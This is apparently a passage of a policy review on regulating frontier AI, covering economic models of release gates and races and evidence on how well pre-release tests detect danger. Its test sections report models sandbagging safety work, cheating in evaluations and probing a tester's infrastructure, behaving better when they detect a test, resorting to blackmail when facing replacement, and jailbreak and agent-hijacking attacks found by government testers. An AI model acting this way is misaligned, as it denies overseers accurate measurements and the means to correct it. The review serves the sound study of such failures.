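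They also found that requiring a regulator's approval was not enough by itself. The requirement blocks the worst products, but the developer still bears only a small part of the harm from those that pass, so it designs systems that are too risky.

The 2023 recommendation depends on the generous assumption that even a tiny test reveals the harm perfectly. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) drop it in a new version of the paper, where a test may reveal nothing and always leaves some doubt. They also let the developer be more optimistic than the public. In their example, a developer that thinks the disaster is a tenth as likely as the public does expects full liability to cost it about $50 per user, and releases without a test. Taxing expected harm in advance doesn't help, because the right tax depends on the developer's private beliefs, which it has reason to misreport. The best policy in this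 version is compulsory testing, after which a regulator approves or withdraws the product. If nobody can reverse a release, as with a model that anyone can download, the regulator should instead permit only products whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm.

This is a formal case for a release gate, but two features of the model favour that result. First, the developer no longer chooses how novel its system is, so the earlier objection to relying on approval cannot arise. Second, Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so anyone who thinks regulators exaggerate AI risk, or are as poorly informed as developers, can reject the policy without disputing the mathematics.

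In the model, a developer will still voluntarily limit a release if it sees enough risk to itself. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. They describe the American approach as relying mainly on liability after the fact, which works best when developers understand the risks much better than officials and can pay for the damage. But a developer can't pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

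### When it pays to wait

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. Each sector can keep the old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. If it comes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Waiting therefore has value even for a risk-neutral planner, because it avoids irreversible harm.

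Before any disaster, and provided the damage would outweigh the new technology's benefits, a sector should switch only when

α*Q*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > μλη [ *Q*<sub>O</sub>/(ρ − *g*<sub>O</sub>) − (α − δ)*Q*<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − *g*<sub>N</sub>) ]

The left side is the yearly gain from switching, where *Q*<sub>N</sub> and *Q*<sub>O</sub> are the quality of the new and old technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected yearly loss. It is the product of the current probability that a disaster is coming (μ), the rate at which it would arrive (λ), the chance of being unable to switch back (η) and the long-run loss from being stuck with the new technology. That long-run loss depends on the damage (δ), the discount rate (ρ) and the two technologies' growth rates (*g*<sub>N</sub> and *g*<sub>O</sub>).

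Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration assumes a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50% chance that a sector is stuck with the new technology. The discount rate is 4%, and the old technology grows at 2% a year. In one sector, the damage would be twice the sector's output and the new technology grows at 2.6% a year. After 10 years, the gain from switching is about 6% of the old technology's output and the expected loss is 41%, so the sector should wait. After 30 years, the gain is 20% and the loss is 18%. The sector should switch at about year 29.

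If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, the same sector should wait until about year 37. Faster growth makes the technology more attractive but also makes a disaster more damaging, and in this model the second effect outweighs the first when damages are large. Full adoption across the economy takes about 40 years with slower growth and almost 60 with faster growth. For sectors where the damage would be small, faster growth justifies more adoption.

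Companies that bear only part of the damage from a new technology adopt it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman find that officials who can't set a separate tax for each sector can still improve outcomes by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low. This finding is a more direct argument for rules about where people can use AI than for tests of frontier models. It also applies better to accidents than to attacks, since a government can tell hospitals or power companies to wait but has no such control over criminals.

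The case for waiting also depends on how society learns about harms. In the model, evidence arrives at the same rate regardless of how many sectors use the technology. If people learn about harms mainly through use, they learn less by waiting. Guerreiro and colleagues cite later work in which learning through use justifies faster adoption when adoption is reversible. Adoption of a frontier model is only partly reversible, because its developer can shut down access to it but can't recall a weapon that someone has already built with its help.

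### Races between developers

A model of one developer leaves out competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ (μ is the maximum capability here, not a probability of disaster) and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

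Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε of disaster risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The teams gain nothing collectively from this, since each still has a one-in-five chance of winning. A safety floor that bound them all would therefore cost no team its place in the race.

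Running the three formulas in the paper with μ = 2 gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, adding teams usually raises the risk, and so does giving teams more information about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. But extra teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own strength, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team. With μ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

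In most cases of this model, fewer competitors make the race safer, which complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrated markets. The result and the worry could both be right, because they concern different dangers.

People in a simple game behave roughly as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This is evidence of how people react to a race, though executives face lawyers, boards and much larger stakes.

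### Newer work on disclosure, audits and partial rules

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The firms race when this risk is low. When it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, and each firm will hold back as long as the other does. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

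For the firms, pacing development to match safety pays at least as well as a permanent race only if the effective rate of disaster is at least

(1 − *g*)(α − β)

where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both advance together. If racing would raise profits by 4% a month and safety moves at half speed, the firms prefer pacing only when racing carries a disaster risk of about 2% a month. The public would want restraint at a far lower risk, because a disaster costs it more than two companies' profits.

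Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' result because their teams choose a safety level only once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting, so they can also use information to detect when a rival abandons restraint. Continuous adjustment seems closer to how AI companies work.

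California's law sends summaries of risks from internal use to a state office, which does little to show one company what another has built. A transparency report published at release comes too late to reveal a hidden lead. These rules may still help officials, but they would not let companies see each other's progress, which is what supports restraint in this model.

Audits do less to address the speed of development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories working through the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common limit on the share of computing power used for capability research lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. Requiring every laboratory to use a quarter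 of its computing power for safety, five times the baseline, lowers the chance only to 53.6%. Restraint by one laboratory also achieves much less than a common rule.

Gan applies the model to September's White House Accord and finds that its audits would not slow the race, because a laboratory would still gain as much by speeding up. That follows fairly directly from the set-up, in which nothing in the accord limits speed. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The fall from 75% to 40% under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it is also an input from that scenario. Because the model assumes these figures, they are not evidence of how well audits or gates work.

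Some formal work also supports the fear that weak rules make matters worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the creator of a general-purpose system and the specialists who adapt it to particular uses. Weak safety requirements on the specialists alone can leave the final product less safe than no requirements would. In one illustration this happens in two of three fields, and rules on both the creator and the specialists avoid it. This counts against regulating only the uses of AI, which is often the light-touch alternative to regulating developers. The result doesn't show whether a frontier developer would cut its own testing after an official test began, since that depends on how the developer and the outside testers divide the work.

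### When a mandate moves the risk elsewhere

A mandate may also push activity beyond its reach. Developers could train or release their models in another country, or users could turn to openly downloadable models that the rule doesn't cover. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) concludes that strict British rules might therefore deny people the benefits of AI without much reducing global risk. It still proposes legal obligations for frontier developers, including transparency and protection against model theft, because doing nothing would leave the country with few tools to defend itself.

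How much displacement matters depends on where the harm falls. Guerreiro and colleagues show that national regulators can act alone if a product harms only the country that uses it. A pandemic or a self-spreading cyberattack crosses borders, so a country that tests carefully remains exposed to models released elsewhere. Market size matters too, because a developer that wants American or European customers has to follow the rules in those markets wherever its engineers work.

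Open models set a tighter limit on how long a testing mandate can delay the spread of a capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the best closed models by about four months. In July, AISI put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. A mandate that covers only closed models can keep a given capability out of general circulation for roughly that long. The test itself uses some of that time, with a 30-day review taking up a quarter of a four-month lead. But if open developers make progress partly by training on the outputs of released closed models, holding those models back slows the open ones too, and the mandate causes a longer delay than the lag suggests.

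Those months would probably be too few to prepare for a new pathogen, but the benefit would recur with each new capability, because the tested models would gain it first for as long as the lag lasted. The lag is a much bigger problem for a rule that limits speed. The common rule in Gan's model adds 51 months, and open developers outside the rule would probably overtake the regulated laboratories within a year if they could progress independently.

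Governments could instead bring open models under the mandate, but many rules favour them. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some duties. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study how a developer responds to such exemptions. They find that the effect of tougher penalties depends on how capable the AI model already is, so the same exemption may affect two developers quite differently.

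Openness could even slow a race. In Gan's idealised case, every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, so none can gain a lead and all slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Real releases come late, leave out private research and reach foreign rivals, so this case is a poor guide to the effects of current open models.

### The $600 billion estimate

Industry groups argue that regulation also has a large direct cost. In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the total depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. In the same analysis, he counted 1,134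 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

The figure is therefore mostly a forecast of economic growth, and it concerns state AI laws in general. Frontier safety laws such as California's apply to a handful of companies, not to most businesses that use AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* argues that the economic gains from AI come mainly from using it, so a duty on a few developers would reduce those gains only if it delayed or degraded the models that everyone else relies on. The estimate also counts faster adoption as a gain, which Acemoglu and Lensman question for technologies that could do irreversible harm.

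### How far the answers depend on the inputs

Models like these can show which conditions a policy depends on, but not whether those conditions hold. In the adoption example, lowering the initial chance of disaster from 20% to 2% brings the sector's best switching date forward from year 29 to about year 7. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that such values are hugely uncertain. Gan's model cannot reproduce the assumed speed of the race if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, or if the period it covers is shorter than about 13 months.

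Some of the conditions these economic models depend on are easier to check than the probability of a catastrophe. For example, the case for combining tests with liability depends on tests that reveal the harm, and researchers can measure how often testers find a capability that the researchers already know a model has.

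## Experiments on how well tests detect dangerous capabilities

In most recent experiments, researchers run a model on similar tasks under two conditions, or compare people who have the model with people who don't, rather than counting how often testers find a known capability. If a model gives very different results on matched tasks, at least one of the results misrepresents it, though it isn't always clear which. These experiments show what can raise or lower *d*, the chance that testing detects a danger, but they don't give a general value for it.

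Capability tests measure what a model could do for someone who works hard to misuse it, while behavioural tests measure what it will do in ordinary use, such as whether it respects a warning. A regulator needs both kinds of test, which fail in different ways.

### Why a low score is only a lower bound

To find out what a model can do, testers have to draw out its abilities with tools, prompts, computing budget or further training, which they call elicitation. Completing a dangerous task without cheating shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have needed a better prompt, another tool or more time. A score earned without cheating is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do for someone with more skill or patience than the tester.

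Test results also depend on the number of attempts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model succeeds at a task in 3% of attempts and that the attempts are independent. A tester who runs it 20 times has a 54% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who runs it 100 times has a 95% chance of at least one. Extra attempts help most when the attacker can recognise success. A hacker knows quickly whether a break-in has worked, but a novice with 100 different laboratory protocols can't tell which is correct. Testing with few attempts is therefore probably more misleading for cyberattacks than for biology.

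AISI tries to test models under the conditions a capable attacker would have. In its cyber tests, it has let models use the open internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. It can do this because developers trust it as a testing partner. A tester without that arrangement would learn how well the filters work, but not what the model could do for someone who got around them.

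How a task is described can also change a model's score. OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and some as work on AI capabilities. The model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description, according to the OpenAI report quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of the sessions that first alerted OpenAI's researchers, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to hold back, and the company's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI's Marcus Williams says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. His simpler explanation is that the model treats tasks described as safety research as suspect but avoids refusing them openly.

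Those were not tests of dangerous capabilities, but a model that reacted similarly to questions about weapons would look safer than it is, whatever the cause. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that a model could temporarily lower its performance on a dangerous-capability test, either on a person's instructions or of its own accord.

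Officials would therefore learn little if developers had to report only scores. They would also need to know what tools the model had, how many attempts it made and how much computing power it used. These details would matter even more under a release gate, because a developer that wanted a low score could get one by putting little effort into the tests.

### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

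*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what people can do with a model's help, whereas most biology benchmarks test the model's answers. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

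Together, the five tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Nine successes are too few for this difference to mean much. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

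In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a novice with only the internet had a 20% chance of completing such a task, the central estimate with AI would be 28%, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The results are therefore consistent with AI slightly reducing a novice's chance of success or more than doubling it.

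The analysis put the probability that AI gave novices some benefit at 85.5%, so the trial doesn't support the claim that AI gives them no real help. It also doesn't prove that the help is dangerous. The trial is better evidence against very large effects, since a tenfold improvement on a typical task looks very unlikely for people and models like those tested.

The smaller results suggest that AI helped participants grow cells. Of those with AI, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. AI was less useful for assembling DNA, where the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

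A regulator worried about biological weapons would want to know how much a model helps the most able and determined of many would-be attackers. The trial instead measured the average effect on paid volunteers with four hours of training in using AI. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some tasks, so success in it does not mean that someone could carry out the whole project alone.

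The models are also out of date. Participants started with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held people back in assembling DNA, and users are gaining experience. Both changes would tend to increase the benefit, but the trial's results don't show by how much. Some developers added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution against helping novices make biological weapons, and the trial would not have reassured them.

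A developer also could not easily repeat the study for each new model. The laboratory work took eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after it ended. A release gate would have to rely on quicker tests, which less closely resemble what an attacker would do.

### Cheating and the limits of METR's measurements

Better tools bring out more of a model's ability, but they also give it more ways to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as any action that breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. In the cyber tests it examined, models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. Some instead searched the internet for the solution or attacked a system other than the target.

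Each of the five models cheated in some of its 475 runs, at rates ranging from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). These figures count both successful and failed attempts detected by an automated monitor, which may have missed others, so the true rates could be higher. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training have a large influence.

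Asking the models afterwards did not solve the problem, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for the capability results it publishes and, to the best of its knowledge, none of those results includes a successful cheat. CAISI, its American counterpart, has also found cheating and built a tool to search its old transcripts for more. This checking takes time, which is scarce if a developer allows outsiders only a few weeks before release.

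The tests can also be hazardous. AISI accidentally made one task impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system.

METR, an American nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had a more serious problem in June 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some of its test runs. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

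No way of counting is clearly right, because a run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting such runs as failures probably understates the model's ability, and counting them as successes probably overstates it. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard. METR had also said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger figures are unreliable.

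This would complicate a rule that depends on a measured capability. If a legal duty began at a hypothetical threshold of a 40-hour time horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it under one way of counting and above it under the other two. Lawmakers could specify how to treat cheating, but developers and testers keep finding new forms of it.

In cyber tests, cheating can itself be evidence of danger, because a model that breaks into the test software has shown some hacking ability even if it never solved the assigned task. Officials who saw only the final score would not know this.

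### When a model recognises a test

Behavioural tests can also mislead because models can often recognise when they are being tested, and this evaluation awareness can make them behave differently than in real use. An early measurement, described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, used 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, and 0.95 on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. All the models also mistook real use for a test too often.

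Later models show more awareness of being tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 scored as test-aware in 43% of the transcripts from its safety audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra (thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that awareness in Chinese models rose within months from almost nothing to near American levels.

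Many of the counts include only cases where the model writes that it suspects a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no such statements from most of the openly available models it examined, and warned that a model may act on awareness it doesn't express. Anthropic's 43% comes from a method that also examines a model's internal activity, so it can't be compared directly with counts of written remarks.

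Regulators need to know how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of a test but says little about how much its behaviour changed, or in which direction. The usual fear is that models behave worse after testing than during it, and several experiments support this. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, describes one in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and fell when they added it.

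Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that researchers in India found an effect in the same direction in ten mostly older models. The researchers gave each model everyday dilemmas with a rule to follow, and told it either that its answers might be monitored or that they would not be. On average, the models followed the rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often when told they might be monitored. The wording of the rules varied, which may explain some of the differences.

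A smaller experiment suggests that the effect can appear suddenly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses a single environment.

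### OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use

These experiments compare one test with another. OpenAI has records of what its models do for real users, which outside researchers usually lack. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, used these records to compare six models' performance in a safety test with their decisions in similar real situations. The test checked whether a model respected a warning it came across during a long task. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

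All six models behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's news report on the study. The usual fear is the opposite, that models behave better when tested. The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones, so they were often aware of the test and still behaved worse in it.

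Hsu and Arnesen think the explanation is what the model believes the test is for. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance, but telling it the test's real purpose or a false one changed performance substantially, in opposite directions. Consistent with this, success rates varied with the model's own guess about the purpose. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, as Infobae reports. They succeeded only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection.

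A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material a model reads, and the model should ignore it. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for an injection will therefore ignore the warning. If the models made this mistake, the test partly measured how well they guessed its purpose, which is not what a regulator would want to know.

Hsu and Arnesen could match the test cases with real ones only approximately, so some of the gap may come from differences between the situations. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* notes more generally that a model can believe a test is real and still act differently in deployment, because the test doesn't represent the deployment accurately. The study also covered only six models, all from one company. And it examined whether models respect warnings, so it doesn't show whether tests overstate or understate models' ability to help with a weapon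 or a cyberattack.

Guessing the purpose may not explain the whole gap either. Attempts with the right guess had a success rate about 15 percentage points above the overall rate of 46.1%. That difference is less than half of the largest gap between test and use, though the comparison is rough because the figures combine several models.

| Study | What it compared | Difference in good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
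| Hsu and Arnesen | A safety test and similar real use, six models | 10.2 to 37.4 points lower in the test |
| Fadelli | Notices that answers might or would not be monitored, ten models | About 5 to 50 points higher with possible monitoring |
| peralice | A task with and without a line calling it a benchmark, Fable 5.2 | 27 points higher with the line |
| peralice | The same task, Fable 5.1 | 4 points higher with the line |

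The results may be less contradictory than they look. If a model adjusts its behaviour to what a test appears to reward, it will behave well when the test appears to reward good behaviour and badly when it appears to reward something else. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a pattern like this in one openly available model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of instruction-following than as a test of its boundaries.

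*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more extreme case, which Anthropic produced on purpose. The company's researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model refused to help with a terrorist plot in an ordinary conversation, but researchers could get it to misbehave by adding a notice that it would be graded and making the grader visible. A test with an obvious grader would make this model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use, although it could also misbehave on real tasks that looked graded.

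OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) that models with better scores in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, so the test is still useful for comparing models. A release gate needs more than a correct ranking, because whether a model passes depends on its score. Two models that both scored 50% could respect warnings about 60% and 87% of the time in real use if their gaps between test and real use were at opposite ends of the range Hsu and Arnesen found.

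### Which faults hide danger and which exaggerate it

Some faults in a test make a model look safer than it is, others make it look more dangerous, and a few can do either, depending on how the tester handles them.

| Fault | Usual effect | Could better tests repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few attempts, weak tools or active filters | Hides capability | Largely, given money and access |
| Unskilled users in a human trial | Hides help to skilled attackers | Partly, with abler or better-trained participants |
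| Underperformance by the model | Hides capability | Uncertain, since it may leave no trace in the written reasoning |
| Better behaviour under test | Hides unsafe behaviour | Partly, with more realistic tests |
| Undetected cheating | Exaggerates capability | Largely, while reviewers can still spot it |
| Counting cheated runs as failures | Hides capability | Partly, by closing the shortcut and testing again |
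| Treating benchmark scores as a measure of help to novices | Exaggerates danger | Yes, with human trials, but slowly |
| A wrong guess about the test's purpose | Either; it exaggerated danger in OpenAI's study | Partly, with more realistic tests |
| Contrived scenarios | Exaggerates danger in ordinary use | Partly, though rare dangers need unusual scenarios |

Contrived test scenarios have long been disputed. In one well-known Anthropic study, models in a fictional company resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Lynch, who worked on the study, told Transformer in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the researchers closed off other options until the harmful one looked best, but that the models could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger replied to critics that the study was openly a stress test and did not represent normal use. A stress test is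 useful before a release because it can show that a behaviour is possible, but it can't show how often the behaviour will occur.

OpenAI has had some success in making tests more realistic. In the June 2026 paper *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, its researchers had a new model continue real past conversations and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave after release. They compared predictions for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half. In 8 of 11 cases, the method was more accurate than assuming no change, and in all four cases tested, it was more accurate than using a set of deliberately difficult prompts. It also brought signs of test awareness close to the level in real use.

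The improvement may not last. OpenAI warns that a model can notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, and that a setting that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Replaying old conversations is also a poor way to find failures that appear only in new kinds of work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that internal use of a model built for long tasks produced failures that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

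The more realistic methods also depend on records of real use, which only the developer holds. AISI or CAISI could not repeat the Codex comparison or the deployment simulation without these records, and a developer may decline to share them under voluntary testing. A mandate could require access while protecting users' privacy.

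## What testing before release has found, and what followed

Even with these faults, tests have revealed serious problems in new models, and developers have sometimes changed, delayed or cancelled a release in response. The public cases give some idea of how much outside testers add to *d*, the chance of detecting a danger, and of how often detection leads to adequate protection (*a*). But they are a biased sample, because outsiders see only what a company or government chose to publish.

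CAISI has published little. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from the standards institute that houses CAISI, reports more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the voluntary agreements also allow testing in classified settings. These are good conditions for finding danger, but the announcement doesn't disclose how often developers learned something new from the evaluations, or how often they then changed their plans.

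The rules for the newer cyber tests are also hard to examine. The White House finalised its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

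AISI publishes more, and so do OpenAI and Anthropic. Their accounts supply most of the cases below.

| Model and tester | Finding | What followed | Would the developer have known anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, AISI (May to August 2025) | More than a dozen weaknesses in safeguards, mainly against biological misuse | OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, partly before release | Probably not all of them |
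| ChatGPT Agent, CAISI (July 2025) | Two security flaws | OpenAI fixed them within one business day, after release | Probably not as soon |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic and AISI (April 2026) | Strong hacking ability | Anthropic restricted access | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (August and September 2026) | "Critical" hacking ability | OpenAI delayed the release and added safeguards | Yes, from its own tests |
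| GPT-6 Astra, AISI (September 2026) | Attacks on targets outside the task's scope | No publicly known change before release | Apparently not |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI (September 2026) | Failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope | OpenAI shelved the release | Yes, from its own tests |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI (November 2026) | Control of a hardened simulated network in every run | No publicly known change before release | Largely, since OpenAI also rated the model "Critical" |

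In these cases, no government tester found a dangerous capability that the developer had clearly missed. AISI and CAISI mostly added information about weak safeguards and about how models behave when nobody has told them to attack. Their unpublished work may include discoveries of dangerous capabilities that developers missed, but neither side can use unpublished findings as evidence.

### Flaws that outsiders found and OpenAI fixed

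AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards is the clearest example of outside testing that improved protection before a release. It began in May 2025 and continued through the July launch of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and the August launch of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI then attacked them again, in a repeated process. The two teams met about once a week.

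AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, methods of getting around a model's safeguards that work for many different requests, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI repaired parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and trained some of its filters further. One set of flaws had let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

OpenAI might have found some of these weaknesses on its own, since its other testing of the biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours. But it acknowledges that outside experts spot problems it could miss. OpenAI says AISI judged the full system substantially stronger by the end. Universal attacks were still possible, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

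The depth of access is a point in favour of voluntary testing. OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, and built special configurations in response to AISI's results. A statute could require companies to provide most of these materials, but it would have more trouble making engineers work with an examiner they resented to redesign a test every week.

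CAISI's best-known discovery came after a release. It used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released product and found two flaws. They at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections, but CAISI then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which uses prompt injection to take over an agent's actions. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used it to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

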